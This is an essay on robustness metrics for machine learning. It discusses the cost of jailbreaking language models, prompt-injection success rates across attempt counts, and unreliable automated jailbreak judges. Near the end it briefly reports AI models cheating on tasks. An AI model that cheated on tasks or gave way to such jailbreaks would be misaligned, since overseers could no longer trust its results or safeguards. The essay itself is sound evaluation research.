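The $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical bound. For example, if 0.3% of candidates worked, 1,000 tries would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the true rate is therefore probably lower, and an attacker should expect to test more than 300 candidates to find one that works. The bound applies only to random search through that collection of candidates, and a cleverer method might cost less.

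Timm and colleagues' results show that choosing candidates skillfully can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to break a model. When an experienced tester chose 500 candidates, 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 12 and 26 times the success rates of random search. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still harder to break, but the ratio between the two models' success rates fell from 3.5 to 1.7.

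The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has the team's software. For anyone else, Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a guide to relative difficulty, not actual prices. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later system, about 40 times as long.

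The factor of 40 compares two kinds of work. The expert found and exploited a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while the experts had to invent an attack on the later one. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone had already spent discovering the known weakness. If the newer attack became public, the later system's figure could also fall to minutes without any change to the system.

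The number of hours needed to break a model also depends heavily on the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also describes models whose parameters anyone can download as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that his team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The figures of 5, 6 and 7 hours do not establish a trend, because the systems and the requests differ.

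In principle, a tester could record the expert hours needed to break a tumour detector or a Go program as easily as those needed to break a chatbot. But experts differ in skill, and an hour of a radiologist's time isn't obviously equivalent to an hour of a Go professional's. A few attempts by one team also don't show how much the hours vary. The measure is most informative when the same people attack similar systems under the same rules.

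### Costs fall when somebody finds a better attack

Every figure so far is the cost of the cheapest attack anyone has tried, and the true minimum could be much lower. *GAUGE* states formally that, for encryption, adding an attack to the known set can lower the measured security but never raise it, so the measurement is an upper bound that tightens as research advances. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which attacks designed around particular defences beat 12 of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

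Encryption schemes have often faced years of public attack before anyone relies on them, so estimates of the effort needed to break them are somewhat reliable. A commercial language model may be replaced within months, and estimates of the effort needed to break it partly reflect how few people have tried. Estimates in expert hours can become outdated especially quickly because attacks can be automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

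Sharing lowers the cost as well:

cost per use = cost of discovery ÷ number of uses + cost of each use

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the discovery cost is $14 per user. An attack found on one system can also work on others. The Go adversary's method worked against two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so the expense of breaking KataGo did not protect them. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a small open model and used them on a larger one from another generation, where they worked 15% of the time. A tester should therefore report the costs of discovery and reuse separately, because a defence may raise one without raising the other.

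Falling hardware prices also lower dollar costs, though they don't affect a ratio of operations. Despite these limitations, if two teams attack two systems with equal skill and effort, a large difference in the money or computation they need is good evidence that one system is harder to break. But equal effort is hard to arrange across domains because some have attracted far more attack research than others.

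### Accidents have no price

The cost of an attack can't measure how a system copes with fog, a worn sensor or an unfamiliar accent, because nobody pays to cause them. It is also a poor guide to how the system will cope, since Robey and colleagues' ordinary image classifier handled random changes well but almost always failed under attack. A buyer worried about poor images from cheap cameras would have been wrong to reject that classifier because it was easy to attack.

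A tester could instead measure the average cost of finding an accidental failure, but this is only the price of each test divided by the failure rate. If a classifier fails on one foggy photograph in 1,000 and each photograph costs ten cents, finding a failure takes 1,000 photographs and costs $100 on average.

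## Can robustness be measured without using accuracy?

A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is useless, yet it is perfectly stable because no attack, fog or broken sensor can change its answer. On a test with ten equally common classes, one of them "cat", its accuracy would be 10% both before and after any changes that leave the correct answers the same.

| Measure | Constant classifier |
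|---|---|
| Clean score | 10% |
| Robust accuracy at any budget | 10% |
| Accuracy ratio | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 0% |
| Share of answers that stay the same | 100% |

The accuracy ratio and the attack success rate both give perfect scores, even though testers calculate them from correct answers. The problem is worse for measures that ignore correct answers. But those measures need no labels, so a hospital could apply one to new scans before any doctor had read them.

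### Stability as a separate property

*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) starts from two postulates. The first is that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a constant classifier is always maximally robust. The second is that robustness depends only on the classifier and its task, not on the tool a tester uses. An attack's success rate is therefore only an estimate of robustness, because a better attack would change the rate without any change to the classifier.

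To get a score, the tester describes the expected changes as a probability distribution Q, which gives the chance that input x turns into each altered version x′. Then:

ρ(x) = probability under Q that f(x′) = f(x)

score = ∫ H(ρ(x)) × G(x) dx

G weights each input, usually by how common it is. H determines whether the score measures the average case or the worst case. Suppose three equally common inputs keep their labels for 100%, 98% and 60% of changes, respectively. If H leaves these values unchanged, the score is their average, 0.86. If H sets every value below 100% to zero, the score is 0.33.

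The formula applies to any classifier, and Q can describe pixel noise, typing errors or worn sensors. But the tester has to choose Q separately for each domain, and the framework provides no way to show that two choices are equally severe.

Tibo and colleagues also prove a simple link to accuracy for the average-case score:

accuracy under the changes ≥ clean score − share of changes that alter the correct answer − share that alter the classifier's answer

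Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean inputs. If changing the inputs alters its answer 5% of the time and the correct answer 2% of the time, it will be right on at least 83% of the changed inputs. For the constant classifier, the guarantee is only 10%.

Other researchers include accuracy in their definition of robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do for corruption robustness. People use classifiers to get correct answers, but a classifier can score well on stability alone by repeating mistakes or keeping answers that should have changed. A developer could maximise stability by building a classifier that gives the same answer for every input.

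A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so it can score well on stability without being accurate. That is a good reason not to use stability alone as a training goal or a legal pass mark. It is a weaker objection to reporting stability beside the clean score, because readers would see from the clean score that the classifier was poor. Tibo and colleagues do something similar in their experiments. They compare the stability of image networks whose clean scores are within a point of each other, and for corrupted digits they report accuracy instead of their stability score.

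### Comparing confidence before and after a change

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, also regard a constant classifier as robust. They want a robustness measure that never rises as the shift gets stronger and that distinguishes models only by how they respond to it. They deliberately leave both requirements informal because the strength of a shift means different things in different settings.

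Their measure, posterior agreement, uses the scores a classifier gives to every class, not just its final answer. The tester runs the classifier on each input and on a changed version of it, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(βFₖ) ÷ sum of exp(βFⱼ) over all classes j

Fₖ is the score for class k, and β is an inverse temperature that the tester applies to every input. When β is zero, all classes are equally likely. When β is large, nearly all the probability goes to the top class. With K classes, the measure is:

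posterior agreement = highest value, over all β ≥ 0, of the average of ln(K × Σₖ p′(k)p″(k))

Here p′ is the set of class probabilities for the original input, and p″ is the set for the changed one. The sum is the chance that a label drawn from p′ matches one drawn from p″. A large β rewards inputs whose top class stays the same but heavily penalises the others, while a small β weakens both effects. The best β balances the reward and the penalty, and it is higher when fewer answers change.

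In an invented two-class example, the classifier's preferred class normally leads the other by the same score on every input.

| Answers that change | Lead of the new answer | Posterior agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.69 |
| 1% | as large as usual | 0.64 |
| 10% | as large as usual | 0.37 |
| 10% | a tenth of the usual lead | 0.59 |
| 50% | as large as usual | 0 |

Two classifiers that change the same answers can therefore get different results (0.37 and 0.59), because one is less confident when its answer changes. This difference matters to a hospital that sends doubtful cases to a doctor, but not to a buyer who sees only the final label. The maximum is ln K, where K is the number of classes (0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for a thousand), so comparing tasks would require at least dividing by ln K.

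The main experiments all use images. Carvalho and colleagues attacked one undefended and five defended CIFAR-10 networks, varying the strength of the attack and the share of images attacked. The undefended network was clearly weak when measured by posterior agreement, but it often looked strong when measured by attack failure rate, which is based on accuracy. It gave wrong answers with high confidence, whereas the most robust network became much less confident under attack.

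Part of this contrast probably comes from a weak attack. At the 8/255 limit, the undefended network's attack failure rate stayed well above half, whereas Robey and colleagues' ordinary classifier was right on only about 1% of attacked pictures under the same limit. With stronger attacks on ImageNet, both measures ranked the defences in the same order. Posterior agreement gave that order as soon as some pictures were attacked, but the attack failure rate gave it only when about 80% were. This makes posterior agreement more useful for detecting an attack on a small part of the data.

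The results don't fully satisfy the two desired properties. Even with no pictures attacked, the networks got different scores, because the search for β stopped before reaching its limit and more confident networks did better. In another experiment, Carvalho and colleagues changed up to five features of handwritten 4s and 9s, such as colour, position and size. With all five changed, accuracy fell but posterior agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. The number of changed features may be a poor guide to the strength of the shift, which would make the first property hard to check.

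Because posterior agreement ignores correct answers, it can also fall when a model's performance improves. In a small test on film reviews, adding adjectives that reinforced a review's sentiment made a language model more confident and more accurate, but lowered its posterior agreement because its responses had changed.

Posterior agreement can still help developers choose which stage of training to keep. Carvalho and colleagues tried this in an experiment where colour was a misleading cue to the digit during training. Choosing by posterior agreement instead of accuracy on held-out pictures usually raised accuracy on shifted tests, with changes ranging from −2.8 to +16.6 points.

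The measure needs no labels and no access to a model's internal workings, so it could apply to any classifier that scores a fixed list of classes. The tester still has to choose the changes and have two versions of every input. A hospital that scanned some patients on an old scanner and different patients on a new one has no such pairs. The measure is also hard to apply to a speech recogniser, because it can produce a practically unlimited number of sentences.

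### Do altered copies get the same answer?

Neighbourhood invariance requires only the final labels. Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, make ten altered copies of each test input and find the most common label among the copies and the original:

neighbourhood invariance = number of versions with the most common label ÷ total number of versions

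If a classifier labels eight of the 11 versions "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the value is 8/11, or 0.73. The tester averages this over all inputs. The original's label counts the same as each copy's, so the value can be high even if the classifier labels the original differently from most of the copies.

Ng and colleagues want to use invariance to predict which models will be accurate on unfamiliar data, so for them the measure fails on a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. A model may start doing this far from its training data, and its invariance would then reach 1 while its accuracy fell to chance. In a simulation, the relationship between invariance and accuracy weakened as the test data moved further from the training data, and eventually reversed.

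On real data, the measure often worked well. The study covered 4,644 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test data. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between invariance and accuracy on unfamiliar data, which is 1 if the two rankings of the models are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Ng and colleagues tried four kinds of alteration on each task.

| Task | Best alteration | Worst alteration |
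|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 0.72 (random mix of edits) | 0.56 (erasing patches) |
| Small pictures of objects | 0.77 (random mix of edits) | 0.37 (flipping and cropping) |
| Digits | 0.67 (moving the picture) | −0.32 (flipping and cropping) |
| Product reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 (rewriting with a language model) | 0.81 (translating there and back) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa | 0.79 (simple word edits) | 0.69 (replacing random words) |

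RoBERTa is a language model trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on these tasks. Simpler text networks without this pretraining had lower correlations.

The formula is the same for pictures and text, but the choice of alterations depends on the domain. For example, flipping an image works for cats but not for the digit 4, which is no longer a digit when flipped. If the original answer is no longer correct after an alteration, a model's stability on the altered copies has little to do with its skill. The choice matters more as the data become less familiar. On sentence pairs based on clinical notes, RoBERTa's correlation was 0.54 with simple word edits and 0.01 with random replacements.

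Ng and colleagues suggest checking how much an alteration increases the uncertainty in a model's output. On digits, the alterations that failed were the ones that increased uncertainty most. The check needs no labels, but it can't detect every bad alteration, because a model may remain confident when an edit reverses a sentence's meaning.

Invariance can rank models by their likely accuracy, but it can't show how accurate each one is. Ng and colleagues predicted accuracy by fitting a line to other models' invariance and accuracy on the same test data, and measuring those models' accuracy requires labels. Without labels, a tester could say which of two models would probably do better in a new hospital, but not whether either was good enough to use.

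### Consistency across subject areas

A tester can also measure how much accuracy scores vary and ignore how high they are. In *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, Yu, Khan and Xu (2022) define robustness as consistent performance across subject areas, such as news and medicine, and accept that a consistently terrible system counts as robust. Like Robey and colleagues, they object that focusing on the worst case gives too much weight to rare events.

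The same variation matters more when the average is low, so they use the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the scores ÷ average score

Lower values mean more consistency. Yu and colleagues tested English-to-French translation systems on a mixture of news, talks, Reddit comments and biomedical text. They scored each sentence with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

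| Training text | Average BLEU | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 32.5 | 26.9 | 0.83 |
| Biomedical | 15.4 | 18.2 | 1.18 |
| Talks | 10.4 | 14.4 | 1.39 |
| Reddit | 7.0 | 13.2 | 1.89 |

The coefficient ranks the systems exactly as average BLEU does, and the standard deviation ranks them in the opposite order. Dividing by the average makes the coefficient depend on quality, which it was supposed to ignore. Yu and colleagues report that the coefficient matched people's judgments of which of two systems was more consistent in five of six cases. Average BLEU would have matched the same five, so this result doesn't show that the coefficient adds anything.

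The figures also mix variation between subject areas with variation between sentences, since a system can translate one news sentence well and the next one badly. A test on product reviews comes closer to the stated aim by comparing accuracy across 21 kinds of product. The least accurate classifier averaged 59%, against about 64% for the others, but it had the lowest variation and so looked the most robust. The figures from the two tests can't be compared directly, because the published review figures divide the variance, rather than the standard deviation, by the average.

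The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, can be calculated from any numerical score, but the result depends on how the tester expresses that score. If accuracy averages 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the coefficient is about 0.02. If the tester reports the error rate instead, the average is 10% and the coefficient is 0.2. The result also depends on which subject areas the tester chooses. A translation system will look more consistent across two newspapers than across a newspaper and a medical journal.

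### How steeply the scores change

CLEVER estimates stability from a classifier's sensitivity to small changes, without running an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the lead that the chosen class has over another class. If the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 6 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse it. In general:

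CLEVER score = min(lead ÷ steepest slope nearby, R)

R is the radius of the region the tester examines. For the whole classifier, the tester calculates a score for every other class and takes the lowest. A constant classifier has no slope, so it gets the maximum score, R.

Finding the steepest slope exactly is infeasible for a large network. Weng and colleagues instead measured the slope at 1,024 random points near a picture, recorded the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to the 500 recorded values to estimate the steepest possible slope.

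The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, and the estimate can be too high. For the ImageNet network Inception-v3, it exceeded the ℓ2 size of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of pictures, depending on which wrong label the attacker aimed for. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of pictures. The score and the attack could also rank the networks differently. With randomly chosen wrong labels, ResNet-50 needed the largest average perturbation of the three (0.65, against about 0.60 for the others) but had the lowest average CLEVER score (0.30, against 0.44 and 0.47).

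A more serious problem is gradient masking, where a network's slopes don't reveal which input changes would fool it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives the example of a fragile network that first rounds its inputs to 255 brightness steps. Tiny changes usually make no difference after rounding, so almost every sampled slope is zero. CLEVER then gives the network the same score as a constant classifier, with no warning that a slightly larger change could fool it.

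Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that a tester who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if the rounding weren't there. They tried this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of masking. For randomly chosen wrong labels, the average score was 0.36 without masking, 0.26 with coarser colours and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

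This answers the objection for developers who test their own networks and know every step of the processing. It doesn't help when rounding errors inside the network accidentally cause masking, which was Goodfellow's other concern. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it directly. A tester could then check for masking before trusting a good score.

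CLEVER works with many network designs and doesn't depend on a particular attack, but it needs the model's gradients and a way to measure distance between inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the way the tester calculates the gradient's size must match the chosen ℓp norm. The score therefore has the same units as a perturbation budget and is just as hard to compare between domains. The output of a decision tree, a common model for tabular data, changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else, so CLEVER would make even a fragile tree look constant.

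## When are two robustness numbers comparable?

Every robustness number is an estimate. A robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 photographs is useful because it suggests how the classifier would do on other photographs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people who compare two such numbers are comparing the quantities the numbers estimate. They write about attack success rates for language models, but most of their reasoning applies to other robustness measures.

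### Two-year and three-year survival

The main analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors have to assume that the result holds for patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better", whatever the side effects and cost.

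Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both estimates more precise, but they would still be estimates of different things. Competent medical researchers would not make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies of attacks on language models often make an equivalent mistake.

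They propose two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

- **Conceptual coherence:** comparing the underlying quantities makes sense.
- **Measurement validity:** each number accurately measures its own quantity.

To define the underlying quantity, a tester needs a threat model with three parts: what counts as a successful attack, how likely an attacker is to have each possible goal, and what resources and information the attacker has. The tester also has to decide how to combine several attempts at the same goal.

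### One attempt or many

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A tester could report either 1% or 39% as the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because most published rates give the share of goals achieved, such as harmful requests answered, rather than the share of attacks that worked.

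The number of attempts matters a good deal in current comparisons. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. Against Claude Opus 5, they succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Comparing only the 3.1% and the 2.0% would make the models seem fairly close, but with 15 attempts each the rates differ by a factor of ten.

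Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. For the higher score, a request counted as answered if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower score was based on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The two scores therefore don't show which method is more effective.

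To separate the effect of repetition, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, most of which changed how random the model's output was. For the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, about 20% of single responses were successes under nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random. Most of the apparent extra vulnerability came from counting the best of many responses, although the smaller model's single-response rate rose more noticeably.

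Repeating attempts had a larger effect under some settings because those settings spread the chance of success over more requests. Three hypothetical systems with the same single-attempt success rate show how much this spread can matter.

| How the chance of success is spread | Success in one attempt | Success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 39% |
| Half the requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 1% | 32% |
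| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

A tester can't calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate without knowing how the chance of success varies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

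Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread from a small number of attempts and use it to predict the result of many more. In simplified form:

share still resisting after N attempts ≈ share still resisting after n attempts × (n ÷ N)ᵏ

The exponent k is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures imply a k of about 0.25, which would put the success rate at 1,000 attempts near 79% if the pattern continued. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values hold only for a particular combination of attack, model, judge and requests.

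They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack was less successful than another in a single attempt but more successful within 15. As with perturbation budgets, a tester can report success rates over a range of attempt counts instead of at just one.

Repetition can also make an attack look better than it is. One large study gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but gave its baseline, the unaltered request, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unaltered request 50 times on one of the study's models, with its output set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the methods may have added little to plain repetition.

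Attack success rates also depend on where the attack happens. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

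Developers don't publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four settings, some at several attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published no such results. A buyer couldn't have used these documents to rank the three companies' models.

### The wrong goals and imperfect judges

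Two success rates based on the same number of attempts can still be poor measurements if the test requests don't represent the harm they are meant to cover. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported success rates of over 80% on two OpenAI models in the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

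Another problem is the judge, which is usually a language model that decides whether each response counts as a success. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

reported rate = (share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the reported rates differ. The error rates in the table reproduce their result.

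| | True rate | Successes recognised | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same. A tester who knows both kinds of error for each system can solve the equation for α:

α = (reported rate − share of failures counted as successes) ÷ (share of successes recognised − share of failures counted as successes)

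For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. But if the judge is barely better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the answer.

Automated judges can be very inaccurate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human labels on 596 responses. Three language models missed between 35% and 94% of the successful attacks. A classifier built for the task missed under 3%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

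*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. However, the sample contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would probably do better on a full set of responses, which would include plain refusals that are easy to judge. The finding still seriously undermines comparisons, because flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in the reported rate.

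Tests of image classifiers seldom need a judge, but a tester can make the same kind of mistake as a judge. This happens when a perturbation changes an image's true label, as in Tramèr and colleagues' digits, and the tester keeps the original label.

### Comparing two domains

Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to comparing domains when they discuss different kinds of harm, such as crime and adult content. A model may score worse on one kind only because the requests in that category were more likely to make it fail. They compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

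They accept the comparison if both sets of requests reflect what people ask a deployed system. The rates then show which kind of failure is more common in use, though not which kind the system is inherently more vulnerable to. The same approach probably works across domains, though this is an inference. For example, a bank could compare how often its speech recogniser and its fraud detector fail on real customers. That would help it decide which to fix, but wouldn't show which had the harder inputs.

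Two different tests can have equivalent threat models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for English and French. By extension, a speech test could use background noise and an image test could use fog, provided both followed the same definition of a severe change. But there is no agreed definition that covers both.

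Since attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a comparison between domains also seems to require equally strong attacks. Suppose 60% of inputs in each of two domains can be broken, so true robust accuracy is 40% in both. If a mature image attack finds 95% of the breakable inputs and a newer attack on tables finds half, the measured robust accuracies will be 43% and 70%. The table model will look much more robust because researchers have spent less time attacking models like it. Giving both attacks the same computing budget wouldn't solve this, since the image attack uses a better method.

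The consequences of an error matter if the comparison is about safety. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) sets no pass marks because acceptable failure rates differ between fields. Aviation can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while medicine sometimes tolerates far higher failure rates because the alternative is also risky. Two systems with the same failure rate may therefore not be equally safe. A tester could multiply each failure rate by the average harm per failure, but would then have to put a missed tumour and a misheard address on one scale, which isn't necessary for a claim about frequency alone.

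Finally, neither score should be close to its limit. This condition is also an inference, supported by arithmetic. If one system fails on 1% of attempts and another on 10%, an attacker with 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time against the first and almost always against the second, so the tenfold difference nearly disappears. Weakening the attack separately for each task, as Howe and colleagues did, would spread the scores out but leave the attacks unequal.

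### Five measures on three image tasks

Comparisons would be easier if different robustness measures agreed, because any of them could then be used in place of the others. Corso and colleagues at Stanford tested whether the measures agree, in a study funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used 521 image models, including 287 they trained themselves. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite pictures or cancer in tissue scans, all from the WILDS benchmark.

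Each model received five scores, mostly between 0 and 1, with higher values better.

| Property | How the study scored it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | Clean score |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy ratio, averaged over two natural shifts and one set of mild corruptions |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy ratio under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 |
| Calibration | 1 − (average gap between confidence and accuracy ÷ 0.5) |
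| Detection of unsuitable inputs | How well four methods separated normal pictures from unrelated ones, on average |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in its label for each of 100 pictures, about 80 of the labels should be correct.

For most pairs of scores, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Robustness to shifts was positively related to calibration on all three tasks. Accuracy on familiar data was weakly and negatively related to robustness to attack. Corso and colleagues conclude that choosing a model for one property does little to determine the others.

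That conclusion needs qualifying, because an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is far from perfect agreement but not negligible. Before calculating it, the researchers sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average. This removes any relationship that arises because a good method improves several properties at once. The result therefore shows only how well one score predicts another among models trained in similar ways. A buyer choosing between models trained in different ways might find more agreement.

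Some methods improved several scores. Combining the outputs of several models raised the average of the five scores by 0.12, and fine-tuning pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08. Only training on attacked pictures consistently made models much more robust to attack. CSET's summary for policymakers is somewhat starker, reporting that almost every change to training improved only one measure. It reports no clear gain in calibration from adding edited copies of the training pictures, whereas the paper found that the best models trained this way gained most in calibration.

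Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models on nine properties. They found no significant correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to either corruptions or unfamiliar picture styles, such as sketches. But most of the nine properties improved together, and more accurate models tended to be more robust to attack, whereas Corso and colleagues found the opposite. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues didn't subtract group averages, which may explain part of the difference, and they used different data and attacks. Both studies suggest that a test with attacks can't replace a test with fog or sketches. Neither covers text, speech or games.

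### An average or a profile?

Corso and colleagues combine their five scores into one "holistic reliability" score, a weighted average with equal weights by default. They acknowledge that this loses detail and that the weights should depend on the use. Results from Hesse and colleagues show how much detail an average can lose. The first three columns of figures are accuracy ratios from their study, and the last is the plain average of the three.

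| Models | Attacks | Corruptions | Other styles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 networks, ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| The same designs, adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 19 networks, ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| The same designs, longer modern training | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Adversarial training raises the average from 0.46 to 0.59, but nearly all of the gain is in robustness to attacks, so it wouldn't help someone who runs a traffic camera in bad weather. The longer training makes networks far more robust to these attacks but almost useless on corrupted pictures. A buyer who saw only the attack score would choose the wrong model for that camera. The average does fall in this case, but a reader can't tell from it where the problem is.

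A plain average also gives too much influence to the scores that vary most. Hesse and colleagues therefore express each score as standard deviations above or below the average model, then take a weighted average. Their best model overall is the least robust to attack of their top five. CLIP ranks 243rd of 326 even though its accuracy ratio on other styles is 1.04, partly because poor calibration and large size also lower the combined score.

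Scores standardised in this way could be averaged across speech and images, but they would only compare each model with others in its field. A speech recogniser and an image classifier that were each one standard deviation above their field's average would get the same score, even if most speech recognisers were robust and most image classifiers were fragile. The same objection applies to any measure that relies on reference models.

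A profile, which lists every score separately, avoids these problems. A hospital can look at the scores for new scanners and calibration, while a social media company can look at the one for attacks. CSET similarly argues that regulators would be mistaken to adopt a single technical specification or test for reliability, and that requirements should depend on the use. Readers can still average the scores in a profile using their own weights, but they can't recover the separate scores from an average, including the average of three ratios in Rabanser and colleagues' agent study.

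Profiles are harder to read than a single score, and a developer can advertise its best column and ignore the rest. A regulator also has to make a single decision. One solution would be to set a minimum score for each column that matters to the intended use, so that a high score for resisting attacks couldn't make up for failure in fog.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a recent tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, not all of them about robustness, and different models lead on different ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks least often, 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time.
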